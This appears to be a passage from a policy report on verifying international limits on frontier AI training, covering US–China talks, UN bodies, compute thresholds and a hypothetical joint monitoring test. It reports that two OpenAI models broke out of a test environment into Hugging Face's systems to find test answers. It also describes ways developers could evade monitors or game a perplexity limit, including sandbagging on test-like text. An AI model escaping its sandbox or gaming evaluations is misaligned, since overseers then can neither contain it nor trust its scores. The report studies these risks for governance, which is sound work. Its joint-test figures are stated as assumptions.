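| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely |

Real proposals cover this whole range. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them in 2026. Four would forbid training above a set level, which is 10²⁷ FLOP in two proposals, 10²⁵ in one and 10²⁴ in another. The strictest proposal would also monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. 100 chips could complete a run of that size in about three days.

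A lower limit also gives verifiers more places to check. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and 1,325 to 30,000 are above 1 MW. Many other buildings also use that much electricity. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, verifiers would have to worry about 1,000 missing chips, or 0.005 per cent of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before other parts of the system, because tracking new chips and monitoring known ones depend much less on the size of the site.

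Keeping the limit fixed causes a different problem, because a limit that at first applied only to the most advanced models would soon apply to many routine ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the compute used to train leading models had doubled about every six months for a decade. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Governments would be inspecting more and more ordinary work while some of the dangerous work dropped below the limit. Training compute also excludes the computing used to improve a finished model or run it, and Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may have to cover both.

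Governments could try to slow the decline by restricting research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, including search warrants, reviews of training code and protection for whistleblowers. Some are not ready to use, and Scher suggests that others may prove undesirable. Some algorithm research needs far less computing than training a leading model, so chip counts and power meters would help much less. Inspectors would have to judge what scientists were trying to find out, as they would have had to do in biological laboratories.

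## Where AI specialists meet negotiators, 2024–2026

Governments that wanted to limit AI training would have to decide where to set the limit, how often to lower it and how much inspectors could see. Negotiators can hardly make those choices without people who know how chips and models work. By December 2026, specialists had some access to governments through four official channels. None of these channels has announced a joint practical test.

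| Channel | Mandate | Members | Who receives its work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Senior officials; no technical members named | The two governments' lead trade negotiators | Before any talks on limits |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess evidence, without setting rules | 40 experts in a personal capacity | All UN member states | Before any talks on limits |
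| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Advise on science | Scientific advisers | The UN Secretary-General | Before any talks on limits |
| Autonomous weapons group | Draft rules within two years | Government delegations | States in the conventional weapons treaty | After 13 years of discussion |

### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and reached no agreement. American commentators usually blame a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, add that,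 as a result, the discussion shifted to politics and trade.

China's own account of the meeting, which Geopolitechs published in English, complicates this story. Yang Tao, a Foreign Ministry official, led the Chinese side, but the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator also sent representatives. It is unclear from the account whether any of them were engineers. Seth Center, one of the Americans in charge, came from the State Department. The delegations' agendas probably mattered more than their members' professions, since China used the meeting to object to American restrictions.

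In 1958 the Soviet and American governments also disagreed about the purpose of their Geneva meeting, but their experts had a specific problem to solve and produced a joint report. The 2024 delegations were told only to discuss AI risks in general terms, so even two teams of engineers might have found little to agree on.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Interest revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and withheld the model from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models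 away from malicious groups. Five days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that there would be a dialogue but did not mention a protocol, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

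The United States and China described the dialogue differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. Both versions limit the dialogue to discussing risks and benefits, and neither gives it a technical question to answer.

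Placing the dialogue in the trade talks puts Bessent and He in charge of it. They have enough authority to act on what they hear, unlike the people most expert groups report to. But Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, wants AI safety kept separate from export controls so that neither side can trade one for the other. That will be difficult when the same two officials are responsible for both.

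### What would count as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical measure the governments have agreed on. Bessent wants the two countries to agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

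OpenAI disclosed that in the summer of 2026 two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

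If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing promptly, because OpenAI did not yet know what its models had done. Beijing might have detected the attack first and then had to decide whether it was deliberate. A useful channel therefore needs rules on what companies must record and how quickly they must tell their own governments. It also needs engineers on both sides who can compare evidence during an incident, when neither government will want to reveal much about its networks.

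### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account so far of the dialogue's agenda. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is a good subject for specialists because both countries have people who do it and neither has settled on its methods.

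Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

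The main AI result was a statement about weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement's scope is uncertain because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. He also did not describe any way to verify the agreement.

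The leaders' meeting produced no standing technical group, and neither government had announced one by early December. It is also unclear whether the meeting counted as the dialogue session planned for November. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described that session as due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Exchanging methods or negotiating limits

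American specialists disagree about what the dialogue should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander describe three positions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and share what they know about testing and reducing risks, without bargaining.

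Under their approach, each government would take only the precautions it considered worthwhile anyway. They cite a 2024 statement in which Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its policy conditional on the other's. Such commitments need no verification, so they are much easier to reach while the two governments distrust each other. But without verification, these commitments cannot support a limit that would put a country at a disadvantage if its rival cheated.

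An exchange of methods could still help prepare for such a limit. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered its results similar to his company's. The similarity is encouraging, although separate tests by two laboratories provide less evidence than a joint test of the same model would.

Joint testing of models would also have to be more guarded than the seismologists' exchange of earthquake data. Singer advises each side not to reveal how it gets models to disclose sensitive information, or what specialist biological knowledge it uses. A test that leaves these out may underestimate what a determined user could get from the model. The two governments could begin with harmless tasks to check whether their testers get the same scores, and move to dangerous ones later.

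Unofficial talks have gone further on definitions. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run fourteen rounds of a dialogue on AI and international security. At the thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through specific scenarios, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 40 attended the next round, in Munich in February 2026, and tried to clarify what "loss of control" means, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

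The incident channel needs such a definition. Like the GSE, the dialogue also brings together people who may later advise their governments. But it has no mandate from either government, and officials can ignore its conclusions.

### The United Nations panel and the brief on verification

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without setting rules. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) describes the panel's preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva.

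The report estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so an agreement between the two could cover around 90 per cent of it. Most of the governments that receive the panel's work have very little large-scale computing to limit, though they would have to live with what those two countries build.

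The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments want reliable evidence before they make rules, but the technology has often changed by the time enough has accumulated. It notes that AI companies still run many safety assessments themselves, and calls for stronger independent evaluation. This is sensible advice, but the panel's role is to assess evidence, while the GSE's task is to design a system and find out whether it works.

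The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board addresses verification more directly in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI Models*, which considers computing power, audits by people, the possible roles of international bodies and ways to overcome resistance to verification. The brief surveys possible methods, but the Board did not test them on equipment from rival states. The Secretary-General can circulate the Board's advice and encourage governments to use it, but cannot open negotiations between Washington and Beijing.

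### Experts who draft rules for autonomous weapons

The UN's work on autonomous weapons is much closer to a negotiation. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A group of governmental experts has led the discussions since 2017 under a treaty on conventional weapons. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the group's mandate for 2024–2026 was to formulate elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether the result would be legally binding.

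On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave the experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments again left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

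The group's members speak for governments, despite its title, and even technical definitions divide them along political lines. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, because a looser one might include existing guided missiles. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing both might make the definition too narrow. Bruun and colleagues trace such disputes to governments' interests in how many of their weapons the rules would cover. An engineer could explain how each definition would apply to a particular missile, but could not decide whether the missile should be legal.

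The group has also spent years on how much human involvement is enough, a question the Shenzhen statement left open. In 2025 most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The United States accepted such control as useful guidance but denied that existing law required it. The draft the group discussed that year had parts on definitions, humanitarian law, prohibitions, compliance measures and accountability, but none specifically on verifying another state's weapons. Such verification would be hard, because a system that waits for a human to approve each attack may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

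### What AI company staff asked for

The strongest call for work on verification tools came from employees of leading AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The signatories were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

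The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Experts told Nolan that a company cannot credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want a neutral party to verify that everyone is following the same rules.

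Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman had discussed the necessary tools with the White House and wanted government, rather than any one company, to control them and decide when to use them. The day before, Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that help China develop powerful models. On the same day as the statement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that broad access to powerful AI would guard against control by a few companies and governments.

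Bessent, who would have to take this request to China, did not sound convinced. In September, he said that the companies were responsible for what their agents did and could slow their own research at any time, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The signatories could slow their own research, as Bessent said, but they were asking for a way to know that their competitors had slowed down too, which no company can build for the whole world.

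### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November, four months after the statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

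A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, find their geometric mean and divide one by the result. Suppose that the model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125)^(1/3) = 4

The model's perplexity was four, which means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would require approval for any model that scored below a set perplexity.

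Such a limit would stay meaningful for longer than a fixed limit on training compute, because perplexity should fall when a better algorithm produces a stronger model. This matters because progress has recently been fast. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

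Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it better at finding software flaws, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model this way.

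A developer could game the test by altering the model in the example so that it always gave half of its probability to nonsense words. The real words would then receive 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the perplexity would double to 8. Anyone who filtered out the nonsense would get the original model back. Inspectors who could examine the model would probably notice such a crude change, but a developer might also train a model to do badly only on text that resembled the test.

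Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, although it could still be useful as one of several. Governments could combine it with tests of specific dangerous abilities and records of how much reinforcement learning a company had done. They would also need to use the same text for every model and keep it secret until the test. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own code, so competitors have no obvious way to repeat the measurement.

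The two companies exchanged figures and criticisms within five days, far faster than any official channel has worked. But Pachocki and Kaplan both work for companies that the limit would restrict. The choice of measure could determine which company reached the limit first, and a company that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would have reason to prefer perplexity. Either man's argument may still be right, but governments would need their own experts to check it. Chemical companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention too, but those negotiators could also consult government-backed laboratories such as Finland's. To check a perplexity score independently, a government would need access to the companies' unreleased models as well as staff who knew how to test them.

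## Arguments about copying these groups for AI

People who propose international rules on AI often borrow from nuclear history, and critics reply that the two technologies are too different for the lessons to apply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", usually with serious reservations. Software spreads more easily than uranium and changes faster, private companies do most of the work, and governments do not agree about the dangers.

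Hatz accepts these differences but finds that many authors use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity. A failed plan, for example, can serve as a warning. In the 1940s, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. People drafting an AI agreement can learn from that even if chips are nothing like uranium. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy a nuclear institution, which will work for AI only if AI resembles nuclear material in the respects that made the institution succeed.

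### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws a more specific warning from arms control in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some notice of what the other was doing. A jointly run secretariat would compare companies' records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

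Monitoring this agreement would expose secrets. Daley takes the point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to check on a rival also reveals the rival's weaknesses. The difficulty varies with the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so states can count them by satellite. Fermenters are the hardest to monitor of the three technologies compared here, because they have many civilian uses in factories full of commercial secrets. A cluster of AI chips falls between the two, because it is easy to spot but may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

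Better analysis makes this exposure worse, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also find patterns in harmless records. A series of signed totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The host must also consider what a rival could learn with future software from the records handed over today.

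The host therefore restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. How much doubt is acceptable is a political question, a point Daley bases on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, citing the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections. Opponents of an agreement can treat any remaining doubt as disqualifying and demand more access, which revives the fear of espionage and leads the host to restrict data again. A technically stronger monitor can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both governments would accept.

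The history of the test ban supports only part of this argument. New data in 1959 made the two sides less likely to agree, but as seismology improved between 1960 and 1963, the United States cut its demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven. Better instruments reduced the need for access, and seismic waves reveal little about a country beyond its geology and its explosions. Daley's cycle is therefore a serious problem for methods that use detailed records of chip activity, but a much smaller problem for counting large buildings from space.

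Baker is more optimistic than Daley. Governments have accepted comparable exposure before. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Governments also built their strongest verification systems on weaker ones, for instance by inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although an unnoticed violation would not appear in that record. But Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and Daley calls it conjecture that such methods would work against a state.

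### Daley's remedies

Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. The first, which he calls "filterability", is to build monitoring systems that separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else and let the host check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Technical experts would test how much information leaks when a monitor asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile state.

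A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes almost the opposite approach. Its shared technical body would give national verifiers all the information it receives or generates, and they would also draw on their own intelligence agencies. This would help them catch cheating, but this kind of arrangement is also the most likely to set off Daley's cycle.

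Daley also wants experts to test doubts about verification before politicians argue over them. The parties would agree beforehand on what kind of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the test and let others repeat it. A panel that both sides trusted would handle sensitive tests, publishing the conclusions and their uncertainty but keeping the methods secret. A panel like this would have helped in 1959, when the US government kept decoupling secret. As Daley says, it would be useless if the parties did not trust it.

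Daley cites the GSE as evidence that rivals can do technical tests together before they reach a political agreement. He considers it an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within an established arms control system. An AI group would need short cycles of testing and revision, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Short cycles seem feasible because the GSE's first two worldwide tests each collected data for two months or less. Preparation, drafting and waiting for governments took up most of the two decades.

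### Which institution to copy

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties to help choose their model. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, and these inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

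They therefore propose a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. Its structure would resemble the OPCW's, especially in how it involved industry, but it would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, as the CTBT does. Its network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a state asked or the data looked odd. An unusual reading could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

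The automatic trigger would address a weakness of the chemical weapons treaty, under which no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. But governments may resist it, as the Soviet Union resisted automatic inspections in the first test-ban talks. The trigger would also need a very low false alarm rate, or inspectors would spend their time at compliant sites. The database supports the new organisation only for a treaty with many members. If the first agreement covered just the United States and China, the same figures would support having the two countries inspect each other.

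The database also seems to lack a relevant clause. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors found ten clauses that prohibit interference with national technical means, all in bilateral treaties, and say that such protection would be new in a multilateral treaty. But the draft treaty on superintelligence cites similar language in Article IV of the CTBT, which is multilateral.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, does not argue for or against an IAEA for AI. The study instead goes through 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and considers whether each could work for AI. It discusses three in detail:

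| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, refreshed twice a day | Public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments | High, because nobody has to consent |
| Voluntary reports by states | Companies publish more about incidents, audits and test results | Medium, because companies must be willing |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low, because a central body would need power to demand it |

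The public database is worth building soon, since independent researchers could do it without waiting for governments. But it would lack data centres that states keep hidden, and companies could choose what to report. The hardware list would help most in verifying a limit on computing, but unlike the database, it requires an agreement first.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control specialists are not ready for AI because their methods rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No instrument can show whether an AI model would escalate a war, so AI researchers would have to work out what to measure.

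Fujimoto and Benz are right about measurement, but their proposal to limit computing only for military AI would be hard to verify. Monitors would still need to check civilian data centres to make sure their chips were not training military models. If researchers are to lead, they also need a clear mandate, which the Geneva experts of 1958 lacked.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests doing this research in a verification project inside a US national laboratory, with help from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The project would consider working with similar ones in Britain and elsewhere. The laboratory could move quickly and handle secrets, but China would have little reason to trust equipment that only Americans and their allies had tested.

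### A joint experiment or an exchange of methods

Rivals could build that trust by testing the equipment together. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) and the engineers at Amodo both cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. Each country brought its own instruments, so neither had to rely on the other's measurements. Governments can evidently organise a difficult joint test quickly once they want one. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, dates the agreement to 30 May 1988, and the second explosion followed three and a half months later.

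Some Chinese researchers also want joint work. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that governments can cooperate without first trusting each other, since the Cold War powers developed verification because they lacked trust. Dong, of Tsinghua University, says China sees tests built around American companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests, while the United States gets little reassurance from Chinese promises it cannot check. Dong therefore argues that scientists from both countries and elsewhere should decide together what to test and what counts as evidence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, also discusses how to develop verification methods that both countries would trust.

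MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would limit the official talks to exchanging methods. They rule out both a binding treaty and shared norms as goals, although red lines might come up later, once regular contact had restored some trust. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly recommends sharing limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

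This advice fits the official dialogue as it stands. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the dialogue as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it includes no verification. Such steps can still be valuable. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A working channel between the two capitals would help in that situation even without verification.

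The Center for American Progress wants more from the talks, arguing that controlling AI requires time above all and that the two countries could help create that time by moderating the pace of development. Slowing down together would require the verification that MacCarthy and Schonander leave out.

A joint test of monitoring equipment could fit within either approach. Neither government would have to concede anything to take part, so the test need not be a negotiation. The GSE worked on this basis for years. MacCarthy's earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, called US-Soviet work on verification technology "instructive", though not completely analogous. The best argument for keeping the test out of the official talks is that China might see it as a step towards limits and withdraw from the incident channel too. An unofficial test would reduce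 that risk, but governments might pay less attention to the results.

### How much the differences matter

**Speed.** Arms control has often moved too slowly for a technology like AI. If the computing used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 256-fold in four years, the time the GSE needed to prepare GSETT-2. The addition of Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took effect twenty months after the first proposal. If revising a limit on training computing took as long, the computing used to train leading models would grow about tenfold in the meantime.

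This is a stronger argument for letting a standing technical group adjust the numbers within agreed bounds, as the IAEA does with its safeguards goals, than for having no expert group at all. Some methods, such as counting chips and inspecting cables, also change much more slowly than models do. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments that cannot wait for better instruments have a cruder option: they could shut data centres down, check the shutdown with inspectors and satellites, and let the data centres reopen once better tools are available.

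A model's capability has no stable signal and is much harder to measure than chips or electricity. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biology, where research is widespread and serves both peaceful and military purposes. The comparison is a strong objection to an agreement that limits capabilities directly. It matters less for Daley's agreement, which treats the amount of computing used in training only as a warning sign. However, computing done after training is making that sign less reliable.

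Late detection is also a more serious problem for AI. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes about 29 days. If monitors checked once a month, as the IAEA aims to do for separated plutonium, they might discover the run only after it had finished. Inspectors who discover that plutonium is missing may still be able to recover it, but a finished model can be copied. Monitors would therefore need to detect the run while it was under way, and governments would need to decide in advance how to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that response out of their analysis and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

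**Companies' expertise and secrets.** Much of the relevant expertise in the United States and China is in AI companies and universities, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes. Companies can use their influence to block verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied against the biological weapons protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

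But chemical companies had similar fears and still helped write the rules of the chemical weapons treaty, and many AI company employees have asked for verification tools. An expert group would need engineers from AI companies, but should not let them choose what to measure. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups where technical officials would work with industry representatives.

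**Salaries.** Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. Governments could afford this, though it would be awkward for an international organisation to pay some staff ten times as much as others.

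The GSE avoided a shortage of experts because its members did most of their work at their own institutes. An AI group could borrow people the same way. Much of its work would require hardware and network engineers rather than researchers who design leading models. The shortage would be worst in testing what models can do, and borrowing staff from AI companies for that would create conflicts of interest.

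**A lasting advantage for the leader.** Some people believe that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI system would gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If so, Daley argues, the country that expects to win has little reason to give its rival warning. A simple model shows how this depends on confidence. Suppose a government thinks it has probability *p* of getting there first. It would gain *V* by surprising its rival and lose *C* if its rival surprised it. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the government should accept mutual warning if:

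(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *V*

If the gain and the loss are equal, the government accepts only when it thinks its chance of winning is below 50 per cent. If it thinks its chance is 80 per cent, it accepts only when the loss is more than four times the gain.

This is the most serious of the five differences, because no instrument or change in procedure removes it. A cap on capabilities reverses the problem, since the leader may welcome a cap that preserves its lead while the country behind rejects it, as the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of the 1940s. Agreement is most likely when both governments are unsure who is ahead, or when both fear losing control of the technology more than they fear each other. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two governments share the locations of major data centres and updates on their AI capabilities. This would help each judge how close the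 other was to dangerous systems, but it could also convince one of them that it was winning.

### An illustration: a six-month joint test

The following test is hypothetical, and all its results are assumed. It shows what a small expert group could tell negotiators if two rival governments let it work.

The group's mandate would be to measure how reliably network taps, power sensors and repeated samples of work reveal undeclared training on one cluster, and how much else they reveal. It would not discuss export controls or judge whether the methods were adequate for an agreement.

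**Participants and equipment.** The United States and China would each appoint ten engineers, some on loan from companies. A neutral country would provide the chair, the technicians and a cluster of 256 older chips, since American officials would probably object to giving Chinese engineers access to the newest ones. Each country's engineers would try to hide work from the other's monitors. Each side would analyse the data on its own computers.

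Cankaya reports that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts can come close to the equipment a treaty would need. Engineers could build the taps with programmable network cards, which make experiments easier, or with custom-programmed chips, which are more secure. The group could start with the cards and repeat some trials with the chips.

**Detection and false alarms.** The first two months would go on installing equipment and recording permitted work. During the next three, technicians would divide the cluster into four groups of 64 chips and run 600 twelve-hour sessions. Monitors would receive a declaration for each session but would not know which 200 sessions also contained undeclared training. Suppose they got these results:

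| Share of chip-time hidden | Sessions | Alarms | Rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1–4% |
| 2% | 50 | 11 | 22% | 13–35% |
| 10% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 54–79% |
| 25% | 50 | 47 | 94% | 84–98% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

The 10 per cent row is especially important. A site with 100,000 chips that hid a tenth of its work could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days. Such a site contains about 1,560 groups of 64 chips, which would go through about 3,125 sessions a day. If the site were honest, monitors could expect:

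3,125 × 0.02 ≈ 60 false alarms a day

If it hid a tenth of the work in every group, they could expect:

3,125 × 0.68 ≈ 2,100 alarms a day

A single alarm would therefore be very weak evidence, but monitors could detect the run from the daily total. This assumes that results from a small cluster apply to a large one and that monitors know the normal false alarm rate. A cheat might try to raise that rate while monitors are still recording permitted work, so some of the engineers should try this during the test.

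The test for leaked information would not put any real secrets at risk. Before the sessions, the host would toss a coin to settle each of 40 details of the declared work, such as whether a model had more than 50 layers. The monitors would then try to infer these details from their data. Random guessing would get about 20 right.

Suppose the monitors got 23 details right using data from one session, which is close to guessing, but 32 right using all three months of data. The leak would then come mainly from accumulated records, as Daley fears. The group could repeat the analysis with power readings for each minute instead of each second. If the monitors then got 25 details right but detected only 24 of the 50 sessions in the 10 per cent row, negotiators would have a measured trade-off between secrecy and detection, which VEREX never gave the biological weapons negotiators.

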